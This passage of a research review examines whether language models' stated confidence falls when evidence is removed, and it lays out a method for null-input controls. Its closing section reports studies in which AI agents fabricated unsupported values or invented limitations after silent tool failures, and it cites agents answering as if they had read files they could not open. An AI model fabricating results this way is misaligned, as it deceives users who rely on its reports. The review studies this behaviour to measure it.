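The logit difference still helped predict which answers were correct, raising the AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072 compared with using blur alone. On correct answers, it grew as the images got sharper. On wrong answers, it stayed roughly flat in three of the four combinations of model and task and rose in the fourth.

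The researchers don't count this as a failure of the theory. A contrast difference favours one answer over the other, whereas blur removes information without favouring either, so the theory doesn't predict how confidence in wrong answers should change. This defence is fair, but it means the theory's strictest test can't be applied to complex visual questions.

Another open question, more important for missing evidence, is whether the logit difference already allows for the quality of the image or measures only how strongly the image seems to favour an answer. In the second case, the same logit difference would mean lower accuracy on a poor image than on a good one. To find out, researchers would have to vary the strength of the evidence separately from its reliability, which these experiments didn't do.

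### Stated confidence in medical cases

A model's stated confidence can behave differently from its logits and may partly reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested stated confidence with a graded design. The main model, gpt-4.1-nano, is a small OpenAI model. It read 45 invented patient descriptions, each with three versions of the prompt, and decided whether the patient's memory problems came from Alzheimer-type disease or depression.

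The descriptions ranged from strong evidence for one diagnosis to strong evidence for the other. At each level, some were clear, some contained conflicting signs, and some lacked details such as cognitive test results or a relative's account. These are averages for the descriptions that favoured one diagnosis:

| Information | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Conflicting | 86% | 78% |
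| Missing details | 94% | 73% |

Conflicting signs lowered the model's accuracy by 14 points but its confidence by only 6, while missing details lowered accuracy by 6 points and confidence by 11. Confidence therefore fell too little when signs conflicted and, if anything, too much when details were missing.

Nazzal reports a starker contrast. In a regression that adjusts for how strongly the signs favour one diagnosis overall, missing details lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting signs had no significant effect (p = 0.94). Conflicting signs partly cancel out, which weakens the overall evidence, so the result means that conflict didn't lower confidence any further than this weakening did.

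When the descriptions contained conflicting evidence, all five of the model's wrong answers were about patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type disease mixed with signs of depression. The model was right in four of these nine trials (44.4%), with an average confidence of 72.8%. The nine trials used only three descriptions, so one or two odd cases could have produced this result. The correct diagnosis also depended on the weights Nazzal assigned to each sign, and a doctor might weigh conflicting signs differently.

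Nine other descriptions favoured neither diagnosis, so confidence should have been near 50%. The model's stated confidence averaged 68%, even though every response indicated that more information was needed.

The newer GPT-5.5 got all 108 answerable trials right, with an average confidence of 79%. Its confidence still varied with the evidence, but because it gave no wrong answers, the trials could not test whether it was less confident when wrong.

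### Relevant, irrelevant and false evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, changed the text that accompanied a question. They compared questions without any text to questions with the correct supporting text, about half of it, a false version of it, or text that belonged to another question. In a further condition, they kept the supporting text but added sentences that contradicted about half of it. For mathematics problems, the supporting text was a worked solution. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 questions of each type:

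| Accompanying text | Science: accuracy | Science: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 24% | 92% |
| Correct | 92% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Half of the correct text | 82% | 95% | 77% | 96% |
| Correct plus contradictions | 91% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| False | 68% | 88% | 17% | 88% |
| From another question | 70% | 86% | 20% | 89% |

Adding text always moved GPT-4o's confidence in the same direction as its accuracy, but usually by much less. A correct worked solution raised its accuracy by 73 percentage points and its confidence by 7. Without added text, GPT-4o was already 92% confident while getting only 24% of the problems right, so its confidence had little room to rise.

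False worked solutions raised the older GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93%, even though they lowered its accuracy from 8% to 2%. The model may have taken the solutions into account but wrongly treated them as reliable, since a reader who trusts a solution has good reason to be confident in its answer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models break the Bayesian rule that irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged. But if irrelevant text lowers a model's accuracy, its confidence must also fall for it to stay calibrated. On science questions, irrelevant text lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy and confidence by 14 points each. The model should have ignored the text, but its confidence fell by the right amount given its loss of accuracy. Contradictions hardly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall.

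A source that seems reliable can also raise a model's confidence without improving its answers. Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that both contained the right answer but differed in how reliable they seemed. For example, one cited a reputable authority and the other an anonymous online post. Stated confidence was higher with the text that seemed more reliable (p = 0.015), but when the texts differed in the source's reputation or the amount of detail, accuracy was lower with that text.

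### Repaired exam questions

Faulty exam questions allow a similar comparison without invented texts. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions, many of which contain mistakes. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions and repair 1,143. Some faults were in the question itself, such as a missing condition, an ambiguous statement or garbled notation.

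When questions of this kind were repaired, average stated confidence on them rose in every model tested, by 1.83 to 11.08 points. Average confidence over the full exam hardly changed, as expected, since most of the questions stayed the same. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so this is some of the better evidence that large models' stated confidence responds to question quality.

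It is harder to tell whether confidence rose enough. Zhai and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points, but that figure covers a broader group of repaired questions, including some where only the official answer was wrong. Correcting an official answer can make a model's answer count as right without giving the model any new information, so its confidence should stay the same. The same problem affects the drop in GPT-5.2's calibration error from 63 to 28.

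The repairs may also have made some questions easier to understand in ways unrelated to the original fault. Making similar edits to questions without faults would show how much this matters. Zhai and colleagues suggest that low confidence could help find faulty questions, but an average difference of 2 to 11 points may be too small to separate a faulty question from a hard one.

### When the right option is missing

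A multiple-choice question can also lack a right answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted that option as correct.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, right option removed |
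|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, but removing the right option lowered its accuracy by 64 points and its confidence by only 12. The same change made Llama and Mistral more confident. Llama's token probabilities looked quite different from its stated confidence. They averaged 28% for the option it chose, barely above the 25% each option would get if all four were equally likely.

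A model can often choose the safe option and still state high confidence in wrong answers. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" twice as often as GPT-5, but 42.8% of its responses were wrong answers with high confidence (around 80% or more), compared with 18.6% for GPT-5.

The wording of the added option is a serious weakness. The question still contains all its information after the right answer is removed from the list, so a doctor who knew the answer would want to reply "none of these" and might reasonably reject the claim that there was too little information. The low rates in the table may therefore exaggerate how often the models failed to notice that something was wrong.

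*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models with more suitable wording for the added option. When the right option was missing, the added option was that none of the other answers was correct, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in 82 of 100 questions. When the patient's case description was missing, the added option was that there was not enough information, and the model chose it in 80 of 100. These rates are higher than in the earlier study, but they don't show how much models have improved, because the model, the questions and the wording all differ, and the prompt mentioned that such an option might be present. Afrasyab collected only answer letters in this test, not confidence numbers.

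A high abstention rate can also be misleading, because a model that abstains even on answerable questions would do very well on a test where the right option is always missing. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to ordinary questions that all had a right answer. After preference training, one small model chose it on 86.5% of school science questions, and its accuracy fell by 49 points.

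Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. Confidence fell by only 1 to 4 points under the strongest warning. A calibrated model's confidence should hardly have changed, because the warnings didn't remove any information and accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues nevertheless consider the small drop a failure to respond to uncertainty.

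### Unanswerable questions

Most tests with unanswerable questions record whether a model declines to answer and don't collect a confidence number. The best-known, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), draws on 20 datasets and includes questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Another language model judges whether each response is an abstention. Under its instructions, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, the judge gives only a yes or no.

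Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and did so even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on. This may be because the models detect that a question is unanswerable but don't report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, although their answers often didn't state that a problem had no solution.

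Many newer models abstain far more reliably, at least when the instructions offer that choice. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about four decades of satellite images and lets them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, which is the correct answer to 12 of them. Each model tried those 12 questions three times. Ten models answered correctly in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only five.

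Some models also abstained when they could have found the answer. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of its attempts at questions about recognizing things in the images, mostly without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. Abstaining did improve the accuracy of the answers Astra gave. On recognition questions that needed a map, 98.0% of Astra's answers were correct, compared with 77.9% for GPT-6 Sol, which abstained much less often.

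Abstention is a poor substitute for a confidence number because it depends heavily on the instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models factual questions and a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that told the models how to abstain raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Those models had little room to abstain more, but abstention also rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that abstained between 38% and 66% of the time.

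### Hidden-information chess

A model playing a game has to act even when the evidence is weak. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a chess variant in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely particular enemy pieces were to be royal. The game kept a hidden record of which pieces actually were.

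Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being the royal piece, and only one of them was. A calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times, on average.

The evidence may have been too weak for anyone to locate the piece. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, none of the methods Joshi tried reliably beat giving every remaining piece the same probability. The model's confidence was still unjustified, because a player with no useful evidence and ten possible pieces should give each one 10%. On the unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench, models did tend to state the confidence appropriate to a random guess.

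Captures are also a biased sample, because a piece that is easy to capture may be less likely to be the royal one. Joshi therefore scored the model's stated probabilities on every turn after the opening. They still scored worse than equal probabilities, but by much less.

Other models did better on their high-confidence captures, but the samples are small:

| Model | Correct captures at 50% confidence or more |
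|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a higher limit on output length | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of four out of eight is compatible with either good calibration or serious overconfidence. Both it and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded much more often than they would have by guessing among ten pieces. Either these positions contained more evidence than Joshi's methods could use, or many of the captures came late in the game, when few pieces were left.

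The stated probabilities often had little to do with the moves. In the turns where Flash-Lite named at least two candidates, 74% of its captures were of pieces it hadn't named. In one game, it gave one square 70%, another 20% and a third nothing, then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was the royal one.

Flash-Lite also had the worst Brier score in ConfidenceBench, so its failure at chess may reflect general overconfidence. Joshi argues against this explanation because about 99% of the model's excess Brier score on captures came from high-confidence captures. But the Brier score squares each error, which makes such a concentration likely for any overconfident model. A wrong answer at 70% confidence adds 0.49 to the total, while one at 10% adds 0.01.

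## How should a null-input control be built and read?

In hidden-information chess, nobody could say how much evidence a position contained. A null-input control avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the evidence is and takes it away. Anyone with a set of questions, an answer key and access to a model can run one:

1. Choose the evidence to remove, and check in a small pilot that accuracy falls without it.
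2. Make several null versions of each question: one with the evidence deleted, one with noise in its place, and one with another question's evidence.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the format and length of the prompt.
4. Ask for the answer and the confidence in the same words every time, in a new conversation.
5. Decide in advance how to count refusals and how large a difference would matter.
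6. Run each version two or three times.
7. Compare the versions question by question.
8. Add a positive control, an input with extra evidence that should raise confidence.

### Removing the right evidence

A model may not be using the evidence that a researcher removes. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, gave Claude Opus 5 genetic data on 286 gene-disease pairs and asked whether a drug programme would get past the second stage of human trials. The model was right 78.3% of the time with the data and 83.6% without it. When they kept the data but replaced the names with meaningless codes, accuracy fell to 53.1%, about what a model would get by always giving the more common answer.

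The model may well have been recalling how the programmes turned out. When it was asked to recall the outcome instead of predicting it, its answer matched its prediction 93.7% of the time. If its confidence stayed the same without the file, that would therefore not show whether its confidence depends on the evidence.

A pilot can catch this. On 96 questions about scientific papers, removing the key passage lowered the same model's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.1%. That drop makes the control usable, and the model's confidence without the passage should average about 53%.

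### Matching the null to the original

Deletion is the closest match to a failed upload, but it also shortens the prompt. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that stated confidence in the same partial solution was lower, on average, when the problem appeared alone than when it had additional context around it. A fall in confidence after deletion could therefore come partly from the shorter prompt.

Noise can keep the length and format of the real input. For images, Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a black picture with the same dimensions as the original. Swapped evidence looks more natural, but someone has to check that it doesn't happen to answer the question. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* audited 3,000 swaps between similar images and found only two where the new image plausibly answered the question. Swaps are also harder to grade. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases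 with a similar wrong image, compared with 13 of 140 with a black one.

The best-matched design uses two questions and two passages, each of which answers only one of the questions. Every passage then serves once as evidence and once as a null. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, did this with 1,208 sets of video clips and questions. If c(P₁, Q₂) is the confidence on question 2 with passage 1, the average fall in confidence is

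½ × {[c(P₁, Q₁) − c(P₁, Q₂)] − [c(P₂, Q₁) − c(P₂, Q₂)]}.

For forecaster B this is ½ × (60 + 60) = 60 points. If one passage makes the model more confident about everything, or one question is easier with either passage, that difference cancels out.

### Counting refusals

The instructions have to make sense in every version of the test. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from retrieved documents. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it got 83.7% of the questions right. But "answer only from the context" is meaningless without a context, so this version needed a different instruction. Because the instruction changed too, the difference in results can't be attributed to the passages alone.

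Graders also need more categories for replies than right and wrong. For an agent that couldn't open a file, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) distinguishes between saying it can't answer, giving an answer while admitting that the answer comes from elsewhere, and answering as if it had read the file.

Leaving out refusals can hide a big improvement. Suppose forecaster C declines 40 of the 50 questions without evidence and answers the other ten with 80% confidence, getting three right. If the researcher drops the refusals, C is still 50 points overconfident. If each refusal counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, average confidence is 16%, accuracy is 6% and the gap is 10 points. Both results are worth reporting, along with the refusal rate. A model that refused every question would have no gap under the second rule, but researchers could identify it by its refusals on the questions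 with evidence.

### Comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy

The central result is how much less confidence falls than accuracy:

shortfall = (fall in accuracy) − (fall in confidence)

The shortfall equals the increase in overconfidence when the evidence is removed. C is 9 points overconfident with the evidence and 50 points overconfident without it, so its shortfall is 41 points.

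To put a confidence interval on the shortfall, compute it for each question separately, take the average, and use

standard error = √(variance of the questions' shortfalls ÷ number of questions).

Suppose the 15 questions the model gets right without the evidence are among the 45 it gets right with the evidence. Then removing the evidence changes 30 questions from right to wrong, and the other 20 stay the same. The change in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.49 across questions, so the standard error is 0.07 and the margin is about 14 points. The margin is the same for all three forecasters because each one's confidence falls by a constant amount across questions.

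| Forecaster | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence | Shortfall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 46 to 74 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 | −14 to 14 |
| C | 60 | 19 | 41 | 27 to 55 |

Fifty questions are enough to show that A and C respond too little, but not that B responds by the right amount. Showing that with a margin of 5 points would take about 370 questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing for comparing two models, and the same formula works for two versions of a question. Pairing narrows the margin of error because a question that is easy in one version tends to be easy in the other. In the running example it does so only slightly, since treating the versions as unrelated groups would give a margin of about 15 points. In one of Brilli and Georgila's comparisons, pairing reduced the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.3.

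As in other calibration tests, researchers should first average repeated runs within each question. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Intervals that pooled the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model, so after two or three runs, adding questions is usually better.

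A bootstrap can do this without a formula, as long as it resamples whole questions with all their versions and runs. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) did this with 20 items and 84 replies to each. If several questions share a passage, the bootstrap should resample whole passages. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of the correct size.

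Published results allow the same comparison for real models, though not always with an interval:

| Model | What changed | Fall in accuracy | Fall in stated confidence | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Photograph replaced with plain grey | 73 | 5 | 68 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Photograph replaced with plain grey | 74 | −2 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Names replaced with codes | 25.2 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
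| Claude Opus 5 | Names replaced with false ones | 58.1 | 1.4 | 56.7 |

The grey images come from *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, which reports confidence on normal photographs for only the first 300 of 1,000 images. The other rows are from Brilli and Georgila. False names are a harder test than missing evidence because they are misleading.

Forecaster A also closely resembles a real model. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 image conditions, including a dark one where the model was right 22% of the time.

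### Reading the combinations

| Accuracy on the null | Confidence on the null | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower | Lower by a similar amount | Confidence follows the evidence |
| Much lower | Hardly changed | Confidence ignores the loss of evidence |
| Much lower | Lower by even more | The model underrates its guesses |
| Hardly changed | Hardly changed | The model didn't need the evidence, so sensitivity remains untested |
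| Hardly changed | Much lower | Confidence may be responding to the look of the null |

The shortfall does not measure the overall level of confidence. A forecaster whose confidence fell from 99% to 39% as its accuracy fell from 90% to 30% would have a shortfall of 0 but still be 9 points too confident in both versions. A report should therefore give the signed gap for each version next to the shortfall.

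An average can also hide errors on individual questions. Suppose that removing the evidence lowers the success rate from 90% to 0% on half of the questions and to 60% on the other half. B's confidence, which drops to 30% on every question, would match the average but be 30 points off on each one. With repeated runs, a researcher can check whether confidence falls most on the questions that lose the most accuracy.

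A claim that answers "hardly changed" should also give an upper limit on the change. When the relevant passage was present, hiding the names changed none of the 96 answers about scientific papers. Brilli and Georgila conclude that hiding them lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points. If there had been only 20 questions and no changes, the same reasoning would allow a drop of about 15 points.

### When the null gives away the answer

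The comparison remains valid despite a leak because the target for confidence is the accuracy measured on the null, but the leak weakens the test. If accuracy falls by only 3 points, A's shortfall is 3 points, and A would be hard to tell from B.

*Phantom Evidence* suggests reporting the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the accuracy on the null. For the running example this is 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, even if the questions list ten options each.

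Null accuracy below chance is also a warning. In the pilot for the fog study, models shown a blank image were right only 11% to 16% of the time on four-option questions. The researchers then balanced the incorrect options so that each type of object was about as likely to be an incorrect option as the correct one. Accuracy on blank images rose to between 24% and 30%.

The way nulls are chosen can itself reveal which inputs are nulls. When Ben-Ami and colleagues took all their nulls from before the relevant event in a video, time alone separated the nulls from the real inputs with an AUROC of 0.95. Taking nulls from both before and after the event lowered this to 0.53. Their software now runs this check on every visible property of the inputs before they go to a model. It also flags values well below 0.5, since an AUROC of 0.43 separates the two groups as well as one of 0.57. For text, the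 same check could cover length, number of paragraphs and position in the document.

### When the null looks strange

A model may detect strange input but be unable to detect missing evidence. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to visual questions. Gemma 12B chose it 78% of the time when the image was degraded with noise, 9% when it was degraded with black, and never when there was no image. In the same conditions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose it 81%, 5% and 0% of the time. A researcher who tested only noise would conclude that these models can detect a useless image, but neither would have warned a user whose upload had failed.

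Agreement between several kinds of null input is much stronger evidence than a good result on one. Text placeholders such as "N/A" also need caution, because they can push a model towards particular answers.

### When the prompt decides the result

A model can seem unable to detect missing evidence when the prompt doesn't offer "I cannot tell" as an answer. On grey images in the fog study, InternVL3.5-2B stated an average confidence of 92% when it had to pick one of four objects. When the prompt added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the model chose it every time. The 92% was still wrong, but the model could distinguish a grey image from a normal one.

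The wording of the abstention option also matters. Qwen3-VL-2B chose a longer wording for 85% of grey images, but chose "I don't know" for only 45%. SmolVLM2 chose the longer option on 96% of questions about clear photographs, so its choice of that option doesn't show that it noticed an image was blank. On yes-or-no questions about the grey images, most models answered "No" instead of abstaining.

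Prompts can also push a model too hard toward declining. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), Qwen answered "not enough information" to every claim presented without evidence. The prompt called for answers grounded in evidence, so this may show only that the model followed instructions. The safest control uses two prompts, one that forces an answer and one that allows the model to decline, and runs each with and without the evidence. Neither prompt should mention that anything is missing, since a model told to guess can behave differently from one given no such hint.

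### When the control could not have failed

Some controls give a reassuring result whatever the model does. Ben-Ami and colleagues explain this problem clearly for their own tests. They trained a linear probe to tell from a video model's activations whether a clip contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.905 across seven models, which left open whether it had succeeded for some trivial reason.

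One standard check is to train the same probe on the model's input, before any processing. At the last word of the prompt, that input is identical for every clip, so the probe can't score above 0.5. The researchers report the 0.5 but say this check cannot fail and should never count as evidence on its own. It shows only that the software works as intended. Raw image features are a more useful comparison because they differ between clips. A probe trained on them scored 0.579 to 0.683, and the main probe had to beat those scores.

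Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. On one set of videos, this gave an AUROC of 0.578 instead of the expected 0.5, because some sources contained more clips with evidence than others and the probe could recognize the source. The real result on those videos, 0.827, should therefore be compared with 0.578, since comparing it with an assumed 0.5 would exaggerate the finding.

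With two questions and two clips, any method that ignores the question must also score 0.5, but only if the researchers keep matching clips together when they divide the data for training and testing. In one experiment that separated them, the raw image features scored 0.069, which is as informative as 0.931 because reversing every prediction would produce that score.

A confidence test can have the same flaw. If software cuts a long document before the relevant passage, as Laya's does by default, the model may receive identical text in the "evidence" and "no evidence" versions, in which case its confidence can't change. The researcher should check the text the model received after any cuts.

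### Why a positive control is necessary

A model that always gives 25% confidence looks perfectly calibrated on any set of nulls where it guesses among four options. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes the same problem in physics. A simplified model of a physical system should predict its own future. A model that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Also requiring the model to preserve some measurable feature of the original ruled it out every time. On artificial systems with known answers, the two requirements together accepted all 24 genuine simplifications and rejected all 72 empty ones.

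Confidence must likewise rise when evidence is added. Testing the questions with their normal evidence will identify a model that always reports 25% confidence, provided that the evidence improves its accuracy. If accuracy doesn't improve, a further version with unmistakable evidence in the same position shows whether the model can use evidence there at all.

The simplest version is a hint that states the answer, but it proves little because following a direct hint is much easier than weighing a page of data. Brilli and Georgila added a line to each file stating an answer that was right 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96.2%. When the stated answer was random, the model still followed it every time, and accuracy was 47.9%.

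Evidence with a known value makes a stricter test. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) uses simulated reports for which the correct probability can be calculated. A new report should shift the model's estimate by an exact amount, while a copy of an old one should not shift it at all. For both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference between the effects of a new report and a copy was almost exactly right, and a paraphrase had almost the same effect as a copy. Strong models can therefore respond to evidence by the right amount when its value is this clear, but evidence such as an X-ray doesn't come with numbers that specify its value.

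### Are null inputs realistic?

Artificial noise, such as random pixels or shuffled words, can show that a model's confidence does not depend on the evidence. But because people rarely ask chatbots about such inputs, these tests don't measure how often a user would be misled.

Missing evidence is common in ordinary software, where uploads fail and searches return nothing. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up facts, such as a bank balance, with a tool that always failed. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or blamed an invented rule or limitation. No replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but returned a redacted value, 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% for empty results.

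*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with four agents. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of the runs ended with a specific wrong answer presented as fact. When the system denied permission outright, the agents usually admitted that they had failed.

These studies support using realistic nulls, especially silent ones, since an error message makes it much easier for the model to notice that the input is missing. Sethi and colleagues also cut dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence that made the model write, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. That is a useful safeguard for a product, but a researcher who put the same sentence in a control would be testing the safeguard rather than the model's ordinary behaviour.

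Neither study measured how far stated confidence fell. Adding a confidence question to the same failed lookups would be easy. Confidence in any specific figure should be close to zero, because nobody can guess an invented customer's bank balance to the cent.
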